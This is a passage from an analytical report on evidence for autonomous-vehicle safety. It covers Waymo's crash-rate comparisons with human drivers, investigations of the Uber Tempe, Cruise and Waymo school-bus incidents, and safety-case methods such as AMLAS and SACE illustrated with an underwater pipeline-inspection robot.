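| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the vehicle itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

These counts include crashes that other drivers caused. The percentages imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024, and three crashes with serious injuries or deaths where human drivers would have had 58.

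Crash rates matter more than crash counts when a fleet is growing. Enrico (2026) reported in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled while its crash rate per mile fell. Los Angeles is nevertheless the city where Waymo reports the smallest reduction in injury crashes, at 65%.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Rules for automated vehicles require Waymo to report even minor contact to federal authorities, while human drivers often report nothing. To compare the two fairly, the company starts with police-reported crashes and official mileage for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and excludes motorways, which its cars have barely used so far.

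It then counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so dividing the number of human crashes by total mileage and comparing the result with Waymo's rate would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

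Waymo next adjusts the human crash figures for location, because dense streets have more crashes and its cars spend much of their time on them. It weights each area in the human figures by that area's share of its own mileage. The resulting benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

Waymo also corrects the human benchmark for injury crashes that are never reported to the police. A federal study put their share at 32%, so every 68 reported crashes represent 100 real ones, and the correction raises the benchmark by 47%. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are in those comparisons.

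### What the confidence intervals cover

Waymo calculates its intervals from crash counts using the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. For three serious crashes, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from 0.6 to 8.8. Even the upper end is 85% below the benchmark prediction of 58, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

The intervals are a more useful warning when the count is zero. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about ten. A fleet expected to have as many as 3.7 such crashes could still have none, so the true reduction might be only 63%.

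Such intervals account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark. Waymo acknowledges that it has no straightforward way to calculate the uncertainty in the 32% figure and that under-reporting may vary by city.

### Rear-end crashes improve least

The reductions are uneven across types of crash. These are the company's counts for crashes with any reported injury.

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
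|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, after an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |

Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, probably because other people drive into its cars. A robotaxi can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead, but it has much less control over the driver behind, beyond not braking without good reason. Among crashes in which an airbag deployed, rear-end crashes fell by 41%, while head-on and secondary crashes, which were fewer, showed no statistically significant reduction.

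### An outside check

The best independent test so far comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted only the robotaxi crashes that a human driver would have reported, instead of correcting the human figures upward as Waymo does.

The researchers began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents, and then excluded those that were not crashes, did not happen on a public road or happened under manual control, which left 736. For each one, they judged from the written description whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 159.

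Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas (95% interval 60% to 75% lower). Waymo cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into Waymo cars from behind 40% less often, although that difference could be due to chance.

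The two analyses disagree about San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer reportable crashes there, while Waymo lists 90% fewer injury crashes. Part of the gap comes from comparing crashes of different severity, since Teoh and colleagues found 76% fewer injury crashes. Much of the rest comes from the human benchmark, which is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in their analysis and 6.71 in Waymo's, or about 4.6 before the correction for under-reporting. Teoh and colleagues based their benchmark on the whole urban area, including Oakland, and did not give extra weight to the dense streets where robotaxis operate.

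Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate even when the comparison is deliberately unfair to Waymo. Its rate of 0.67 counts every alleged injury, including minor ones that human drivers would not have reported. This is still about 55% lower than the IIHS human rate of 1.49 for all cities, which is not corrected for location or missing reports. The exact size of the benefit is uncertain, but it remains under every plausible benchmark in both analyses.

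The outside check by Teoh and colleagues adds little evidence about cyclists because it counted only three crashes with them. The crash rate was 19% above the human rate, but the uncertainty interval runs from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high. Waymo's larger count of cyclist injuries is better evidence, although it comes from the company.

### What the record shows about deaths

No federal report in Teoh and colleagues' sample described a fatal crash involving a level 4 vehicle, but this is weak evidence that the vehicles are safer than human drivers. In the same places, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. (This is higher than the national rate of 1.09 partly because a crash between two cars counts once for each car.) At the human rate, a fleet would be expected to have 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles and would have a one-in-three chance of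 having none.

Waymo's longer record, through June 2026, covers 271.3 million miles. Human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over that distance at the IIHS rate. But Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries, so its summary shows only that at most three crashes in that category were fatal. The category also leaves out any crash for which the company had not yet obtained a police report. A fleet that matched human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time, so an upper limit of three does not by itself establish that Waymo's cars kill fewer people.

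Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison and will add one later. It should publish the number anyway, with a wide interval. If six fatal crashes were expected and none had happened, that would already be fairly strong evidence. Researchers can work towards a count themselves, because Waymo's downloadable list links each crash to its federal report.

Waymo also points to simulations of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results suggest that software that is never drunk or distracted would prevent many of the kinds of deaths human drivers cause, but simulations of human crashes cannot reveal deaths that only a machine would cause.

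### Objections and replies

Waymo employees wrote the company's studies and chose the benchmark. They defend the results by noting that the crash reports are public, the data can be downloaded and the methods have passed peer review. The IIHS result makes this defense much stronger. However, even IIHS had to take the mileage from Waymo, since no one else records it. A modest error in the mileage would shift the rates only slightly. To account for the whole 68% difference, Waymo would have to have overstated its mileage roughly threefold.

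Insurance claims provide data that do not depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared claims over about 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo's vehicles than for human drivers. Compared with human drivers in recent-model cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo staff took part in the study, so it is not fully independent. Washington (2026) reported in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that the insurers' trade association NAMIC is asking for credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of losses before its members price automated miles differently.

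The record covers a few mostly warm cities, with little or no snow and almost no motorway driving. Restricting the human figures to the same counties and road types makes the comparison fairer, but doesn't show how the cars would perform elsewhere. Some differences also remain within those cities. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS sample happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Neither analysis could adjust for time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour. The lack of this adjustment may make Waymo look worse, since crash rates are higher late at night and 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers.

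Empty cars also affect the figures, because a robotaxi on its way to collect someone has no occupant to injure. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles were empty. Waymo replies that its counts include people outside the car, and that airbag deployments, which can happen in an empty car, have fallen by a similar amount. This is a good answer to the claim that the improvement isn't real.

The number of crashes the service prevents also depends on how many miles it drives empty and how its passengers would otherwise have travelled. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of the company's miles in California carry no passenger. If each passenger mile requires one empty mile and replaces one mile of ordinary driving, Waymo would have 1.34 injury crashes for every 3.77 in the driving it replaced, a reduction of 64%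 instead of 82%. A trip that replaces a bus ride may add to the number of crashes.

Remote staff are also part of the system. When a Waymo car meets a confusing situation, it can contact a person for more information. Waymo says that these people do not drive the car and that an outside audit found its programme consistent with industry practice. The safety record therefore measures the software and its human support together, which matters a great deal when judging the software. That record might not hold if the company reduced the number of remote staff per car.

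Software updates raise a harder problem, because one operating record can cover several versions of the software. Waymo pools data from every release since its driverless service began, and says that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse. Vehicle-safety researchers often pool data in this way, and about four-fifths of the miles date from after January 2025, so old releases do not dominate the total. The pooled record is good evidence that the company's way of developing and checking software has worked so far.

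It is much weaker evidence about the release now on the road. Between February 2025 and June 2026, the fleet averaged about 12.6 million miles a month. At that pace, a single release would have to run for 22 months without a death or an update to meet Kalra and Paddock's minimum. A larger fleet will reach that mileage sooner, but it will also put any new fault in more cars at once.

Finally, average human driving may be too low a standard, because the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) makes this complaint in its title, and Teoh and colleagues accept that a lower crash rate than humans' does not by itself make a system "safe". Waymo has compared its software with a model of a sober, attentive driver, but it cannot calculate such drivers' real crash rate because nobody knows how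 many miles they drive. The average is still the right comparison for predicting what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic, but not for a passenger deciding between a robotaxi and a careful friend.

### What other operators publish

No other company's record allows a similar comparison. US operators must report crashes but not mileage, so, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains, it is impossible to know how often these companies' vehicles crash. Teoh and colleagues found 50 reportable crashes for Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023, and 10 for Zoox. Zoox's rate would be one crash per 2 million miles if its vehicles had driven 20 million miles, but one per 20,000 if they had driven 200,000.

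Tesla's driverless cars had covered only about 380,000 miles by late July 2026, according to 凤凰网's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026). At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have 1.5 reportable crashes over that distance, so even a perfect record would have been weak evidence of safety. Waymo's results cannot stand in for those of its competitors, whose sensors, software and operating areas are different. Teoh and colleagues want the federal government to require companies to report mileage by month and location, with separate figures for supervised and driverless operation. This would take companies little effort, since they already know how far their cars drive.

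### The record against the case for explainable design

In 2022, Sifakis and Harel argued that systems based solely on machine learning, such as Waymo's platform, fail to provide the necessary trustworthiness. They also called the platform's lack of explainability a key barrier to critical use. Waymo's record since then counts against the first claim. Sifakis and Harel define trustworthiness by how a system behaves, and a service with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers has shown a good deal of it on the streets where it operates.

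The record measures a whole service, including its maps, remote staff, maintenance and restrictions on where the cars may go, so it does not show that the learned components produced this result by themselves. It also does not explain why the cars avoid crashes, which engineers would need to know to predict how the cars would behave on a new type of road.

Waymo is also far from demonstrating the failure rate that Sifakis demands. Assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles is about 11 million hours. Three serious crashes in that time is a rate of about 28 per 100 million hours, and Sifakis's limit is around one. Other drivers may have caused some of those crashes, but even with no serious crashes, a record of this length could only have shown that the rate was below about 28. The human benchmark at the same assumed speed is more than 500. A regulator who insisted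 on Sifakis's figure would refuse a service that has injured far fewer people than the drivers it replaces, because it lacked evidence that no fleet could supply for many years.

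## Accident and incident investigations

A crash rate measures how often a fleet's vehicles crash, but does not explain why. Investigators start from one event and trace its causes through recordings, software logs, company documents and interviews. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents. It determines a probable cause and recommends changes, but does not assign blame. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, investigates possible defects and can demand a recall.

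Investigators can often reconstruct a crash to a fraction of a second and trace it to decisions that managers made months earlier. A single event can also refute a general claim, such as that a company's cars always stop for school buses, but it cannot show how common the failure is. That would require counting all the similar situations in which nothing went wrong.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

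| Seconds before impact | Speed | Software's label for the woman | Software's prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Vehicle or unknown, changing several times | Stationary, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary, then riding along the next lane |
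| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | Collision imminent; held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected her early enough, but the software never labelled her as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

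Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision, not just to lessen the impact.

The failure to predict the woman's path mattered more than the widely discussed delay. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from her when the delay began. Even without the delay, it would have hit her at 30 mph or more under the software's limit on how quickly braking could build up. If the software had predicted her path correctly 2.5 seconds before impact, the car would have had about 48 metres to stop and needed about 42.

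The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes and looked up about a second before the impact. NTSB investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. They named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes. Research had already shown that people are very bad at watching for rare failures in a reliable machine, so relying on one person to do so was also a design fault.

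Uber had removed other protections too. About five months earlier, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointed at the operators but rarely checked the recordings. It also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize between their commands. In Volvo's simulations, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but in a separate track test in Britain, the standard car also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably.

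### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Fortune (2024) reports that the robotaxi ran over her and stopped, but its software misclassified the crash as a side impact. The robotaxi then began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her 20 feet, causing severe injuries.

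Cruise described the first impact as unavoidable, but the dragging that followed was avoidable. The software mistook the impact for a minor side collision and fell back on pulling out of traffic, which is a reasonable response to that kind of collision. The fallback was dangerous here because the software did not establish where the woman was before the car moved again.

Cruise's early statements to some regulators mentioned that the car had stopped after hitting the woman but left out the dragging, according to Fortune. In several meetings, employees who knew about the dragging played a video meant to explain the incident, but CarExpert's *GM's driverless car division admits failings after pedestrian collision* reports that technical problems kept it from playing properly. Cruise blamed "internet connectivity issues" for sending only part of the 45-second video, according to Electrek's *Here's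 what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024). California suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October.

The most detailed account comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which reviewed 200,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees. SFist's *Cruise Offers Mea Culpa In Form of Third Party Report* (2024) quotes the firm's finding of "a failure of leadership within Cruise". The firm found no intentional deception, according to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024). That conclusion warrants caution because the companies under scrutiny had hired the firm. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

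The case also shows that investigations in general can depend on the operator's candor. The operator of a driverless car usually holds the video and logs, so regulators may not know what to ask for unless the operator tells them what happened.

### Waymo cars and school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October based on one media report (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The regulator thought earlier incidents were likely, partly because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

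Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. This had not caused the problem until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Cars that had stopped for a school bus then sometimes calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on. The new prediction method therefore exposed a fault in the specification, which let the goal of clearing the way override the requirement to stay stopped.

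Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. However, Austin's school district had told NHTSA about five more incidents in November after Waymo announced software updates, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district also wanted Waymo to keep the cars off roads near schools at pick-up and drop-off times.

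NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a different kind of incident, in which a human supervisor's mistake set a correctly stopped car moving again. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Investigators have not yet determined the probable cause, which may include why the car needed human confirmation.

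In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. The problem therefore continued, but it did not necessarily become more frequent, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the update and the period since has been much longer. If there had been 10 incidents in those two months and 15 in the next eight, most would have come after the update even though the monthly rate had fallen by more than half.

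Outsiders cannot do the real calculation because NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March, but citations also depend on whether anyone sees a violation and whether the police act.

The company has also maintained that its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do. The January incident makes this somewhat plausible, since five other vehicles passed the same bus. Testing the claim would require counting how often Waymo cars and human drivers each encountered a stopped school bus and how often they passed it.

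A Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. NHTSA (2026) records that the child ran out from behind a double-parked car and, according to Waymo, had minor injuries. *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* (Santa Monica Daily Press) reports that a remote agent then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Investigators have not yet determined whether the car should have been driving more cautiously at drop-off time.

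### A cruise ship off Nantucket

Human supervisors failed in a similar way aboard the passenger ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground in June 1995 while sailing from Bermuda to Boston. The NTSB, which investigated the grounding, cites it in its Tempe report as evidence that people become complacent about automation. The ship's autopilot followed a planned route and was automated rather than autonomous, but the officers had much the same job as Uber's operator.

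Soon after departure, the cable to the satellite-positioning antenna came loose. The receiver switched to estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading, which did not account properly for wind and current. It gave a brief alarm and showed a small code on its display. The autopilot could not detect the change and followed the estimated positions for more than 30 hours. The ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course, but no one was injured.

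The officers had checked the ship's position regularly, but against data from the same receiver. A second, independent navigation system was working on the bridge, and comparing its position with the receiver's would have revealed the error. The official investigation blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, and also the company's training and the design of the equipment.

### Which earlier evidence could have revealed the faults

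Some of these faults would have been easy to find with the right method, but each method would also have missed some of them.

| Fault | Could have revealed it | Would probably have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's software discarded positions when labels changed | Simulation with realistic sensor data | Simulation that supplies the correct labels |
| Uber's software did not brake hard to soften a crash | Model checking of the emergency logic | Ordinary driving without emergencies |
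| Cruise's car pulled over with a person underneath | Simulation that continues after a collision | Tests that end at the first impact |
| Waymo's cars gave clearing the way priority over staying stopped | Model checking, or school-bus tests of each release | Crash statistics |
| Waymo's remote agent gave a wrong answer | Audits of remote staff | Proof about the car's decisions |
| The ship's autopilot used estimated positions | A monitor with independent positioning | A monitor using the same receiver |

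Model checking looks especially promising for the first Waymo fault. Engineers could have required that the car always remain stationary while it believes a school bus is signalling, and a model checker might have found the conflict with the other goal. This check needs an explicit model of how the software chooses between goals, which may be hard to extract from learned components. It would not have prevented the January incident, because the agent told the car that the bus was not signalling.

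Volvo's emergency braking was the Tempe car's closest equivalent to a runtime monitor with a fallback. It had its own sensors and could brake without input from Uber's software, so it might well have worked when the main system failed. A monitor would have been less certain to help Waymo's cars, because any rule against passing a signalling bus depends on recognising the signals, and the car in Austin had to send a query about them.

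Uber's operating record in Tempe gave little warning. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles if each run covered the whole 11.2-mile loop, which is far too few miles to reveal much about the risk of deaths. Operators had routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and their interventions may have prevented crashes that would have exposed the fault. The detailed logs were potentially more useful than the crash count, because engineers could have searched them for cases where the software kept changing its label for a person, even when nobody came close to harm.

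Uber already knew that jaywalking was a hazard, because it used motorised dummies on a closed track to train its operators to handle it. Further research into unknown hazards would not have helped much if nobody was responsible for turning known hazards into software requirements. When the crash happened, Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager, and it began building a safety management system only afterwards.

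### Conduct in exceptional situations

Robotaxis can perform well on average and still behave badly in rare situations. Tsipursky (2026) makes this argument in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, giving as examples encounters with ambulances, police officers directing traffic against the lights, and temporary roadworks. He also cites a July 2026 warning from NHTSA about a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews.

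The arithmetic supports him. Suppose one mile in 10,000 involves an exceptional situation, and a fleet has 100 injury crashes per million of those miles. That would be about 27 times Waymo's estimate of the ordinary human rate, yet it would add only 0.01 crashes per million miles to the fleet's overall rate. Waymo's overall rate is 0.67, so random variation would hide an increase this small.

A fleet's average crash rate already counts exceptional situations in proportion to how often they happen. If those situations cause few injuries overall, a fleet that handles them badly may still save many lives. This is a strong argument against banning the fleet, but the crash rate leaves out harm that happens without a crash. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance may contribute to a death without touching anyone, and the school-bus violations did not add to Waymo's crash rate.

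Exceptional situations can also affect many cars at once. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe. The support team was large enough for ordinary days but could not keep up with so many requests at once. This caused delays, and stationary cars added to the congestion. Separate ordinary trips, however many, would not have tested the team's ability to handle such a surge.

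Tsipursky wants manufacturers to demonstrate what their cars do in such situations and to define what remote helpers may authorise. These tests would complement crash rates well, but they can cover only the exceptions somebody has thought of.

### How far a few cases can support general lessons

In all four cases, much of the equipment worked as its designers intended. Uber's software held back the brakes, Cruise's car pulled over, Waymo's cars tried to clear the way for a bus, and the ship's receiver switched to its backup method. Each behaviour made sense in some situation but was wrong for the one that arose. An investigation that looked only for broken parts would therefore have missed most of what went wrong.

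People were also a weak safeguard in three of the cases. The operator in Tempe was not watching, the agent in Michigan gave a wrong answer, and the ship's officers checked one instrument against itself. Successful interventions rarely lead to an investigation, so these cases don't show that human supervision usually fails. Uber's operators, for example, may have prevented many collisions before March 2018.

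The same selection problem applies to organisations. Investigators found a poor safety culture at Uber, but they did not examine companies with similar habits that had avoided a fatal crash. Knowing the outcome can also make an earlier decision look more obviously wrong than it did at the time. The case against Uber is still strong, because investigators could trace how specific decisions, such as removing the second operator and disabling Volvo's automatic emergency braking, affected the crash.

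The Waymo findings are less settled. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months, and investigators have since added an incident from 25 March 2026 to the case. Until they finish, it is uncertain whether all the incidents after the update had the same cause as the one in January.

Learning how a failure happens takes much less evidence than learning how often it happens. Other developers can check in an afternoon whether their own software discards an object's history when its label changes. One well-documented crash is enough reason to do so, even if they don't know how often changing labels lead to deaths.

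## How a safety case joins the evidence into one argument

A regulator deciding whether to allow a robotaxi might receive a proof about its braking, a simulated crash rate, an operating record and a report on an incident. None of these alone establishes that the car is safe, so a safety case is needed to explain how they fit together. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), adopts a common definition of a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of ...", that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

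A safety case has five kinds of part:

- a claim is a statement that could be true or false, such as "the vehicle stays 2 metres from obstacles";
- evidence is a proof, test result or record that bears on a claim;
- the argument explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim;
- the context gives the conditions in which the claim should hold;
- assumptions are statements that the authors rely on without proving them.

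The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. Even five hundred pages of test results are not a safety case unless the document explains why those tests were the right ones.

Many engineers draw the case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Meijer, Mahadevan and colleagues summarise the notation in *Towards the Co-evolution of Models, Code, and Assurance Cases*. Claims, called "goals", go in rectangles. A "strategy", in a parallelogram, explains how smaller goals together support a larger one. A "solution", in a circle, refers to evidence, and context and assumptions sit to the side. A small diamond marks a goal that nobody has supported yet, so gaps are easy to see. Weak evidence is harder to spot because its circle looks the same as any other.

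### A small case for an underwater vehicle

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme funded work on an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines. Researchers adapted the BlueROV2, a small six-thruster robot that a person normally steers, to follow a pipe along the seabed by itself, mostly in simulation. Side-scan sonar locates the pipe, forward-looking sonar detects obstacles, and neural networks interpret some of the data. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* lists difficulties including ocean currents, no satellite positioning, and poor communication, which means a person may not be able to step in.

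According to *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024), the vehicle's published safety case follows the ALARP principle, which requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". A much smaller case could start from the goal "the vehicle is acceptably safe while it inspects this pipeline". Its context would be one site with stationary obstacles and no ships overhead, and its strategy would be to address each hazard in turn.

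| Goal | Main evidence | What the authors must assume |
|---|---|---|
| The controller steers around obstacles | Proof about its neural network and a model of the vehicle | The model moves like the real vehicle |
| The sonar network recognises obstacles and the pipe | Tests on labelled sonar images, and robustness proofs | The images resemble this site |
| A weak thruster does not make a collision too likely | Simulation with thruster faults | Simulated faults and currents are realistic |
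| The vehicle stops relying on the sonar network when its input is unfamiliar | Runtime monitor, and tests of it | The monitor reacts in time |
| The vehicle returns before its battery runs out | Tests of the battery estimate, route and controller | The parts work together |

For the first goal, *Case Study* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2020) calculated every position the vehicle could reach, second by second, for up to 30 seconds. The vehicle had to stay more than 2 metres from the centre of a box 1 metre wide. It did so in three of four starting situations. In the fourth, where it started within 17 metres of the box and was heading towards it, the result was inconclusive because the method overestimates the area the vehicle can reach.

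The proof is about a simplified model, whose path differed from the simulator's by about 0.6 metres on average. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues consider this small for a vehicle 2 metres long that travels at 1.5 metres per second, but it could exceed the clearance. The corner of the box is 0.7 metres from its centre, and the vehicle's nose is about 1 metre from its own centre, so a vehicle at the 2-metre limit might have only 0.3 metres of open water in front of it. In one of the successful situations, however, the vehicle never came within 12 metres of the box's centre, so the error hardly matters there. People writing a safety case could rely on that result but should ask for a wider margin in the others.

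Proofs about the sonar network are less mature. The network labels every pixel of a sonar image, a task called segmentation. *Neural Network Verification in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* (Johnson, 2024) describes verifying the network's robustness as one of the programme's challenge problems. *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024) notes that verification tools mainly suit classification and are still limited for segmentation. Most of the evidence about this network would therefore have to come from tests on labelled images.

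The thruster goal depends on simulation. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) used 350 simulated scenarios to work out how the risk of collision changes with obstacles and thruster faults. In one run, a thruster fell to 60% efficiency and the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 25%. The software then shifted work to the other thrusters, and the estimate fell to 15%. This supports the claim that shifting the work helps, but it doesn't show that the vehicle is safe enough, because few pipeline owners would accept a 15% chance of a collision and the team was still validating the estimates.

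The monitor is meant to limit the harm when the sonar network may be wrong. In *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* (Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues, 2021), it compares the network's input with the network's training data. If the input starts to look unfamiliar, the vehicle slows down, and if it becomes even less familiar, the vehicle stops using the network to estimate where the pipe is.

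For the battery goal, Meijer and colleagues list four things to show: the vehicle estimates its remaining charge correctly, calculates a safe route home, reacts properly when the charge becomes critical, and combines these functions correctly. The fourth is easy to forget. One team could estimate the charge correctly and another find the shortest route, but the vehicle would still run out of power if neither had allowed for an opposing current.

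Writing the case also exposes conflicts between safeguards. Stojcsics and colleagues' vehicle surfaces when its battery is low, and this response takes priority over all others. Surfacing is sensible in open water but dangerous under a ship, so the context has to exclude ships. If the site has any ship traffic, the case needs another goal.

### Methods made for autonomous systems

Traditional software standards expect engineers to trace code back to written requirements, which nobody can do for the millions of numbers in a sonar network. AMLAS, from the University of York, replaces the trace with an argument about how the team specified, trained and tested the learned component. It has six stages, each with an argument pattern for the team to fill in. For the sonar network, the stages might go as follows.

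1. Scoping: engineers decide what the vehicle needs from the network, such as reporting every obstacle within 30 metres.
2. Safety requirements: they turn this into something measurable, such as a maximum share of missed obstacles of a given size.
3. Data management: they state which seabeds, pipes and noise levels the data must cover, collect the data, and check them against that statement.
4. Model learning: they train the network, test it and record the reasons for their design choices.
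5. Model verification: they check the requirements using data that played no part in training, and perhaps formal proof.
6. Model deployment: they install the network in the vehicle and test it with the real sonar and computer.

A failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. If the network misses fishing nets in stage 5, for example, the team may need to collect more images of nets or change the requirement.

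The second stage is probably the hardest. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car must identify pedestrians at a crossing in their correct positions. This becomes a rule that the box the network draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger than necessary. The team would also need a rule about missed pedestrians.

AMLAS assumes that the requirements it starts from are correct, so the safety case for the whole vehicle has to justify them. It also focuses on networks trained in advance on labelled data, but the underwater vehicle's steering controller learned by trial and reward, so only some of the guidance applies to it. Applying AMLAS takes considerable work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a pedestrian-detection component for emergency braking, reports 34 items of safety evidence.

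SACE, also from York, covers the whole system. The latest version is Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues' *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (2026). Its eight stages start with the operating context and the hazardous situations that could arise, then move on to requirements, design, failures and verification. One stage covers what the system does when it leaves its intended conditions, which older practice could largely leave to a human operator. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACE as meant for domains that are complex but known, so unforeseen hazards remain a problem.

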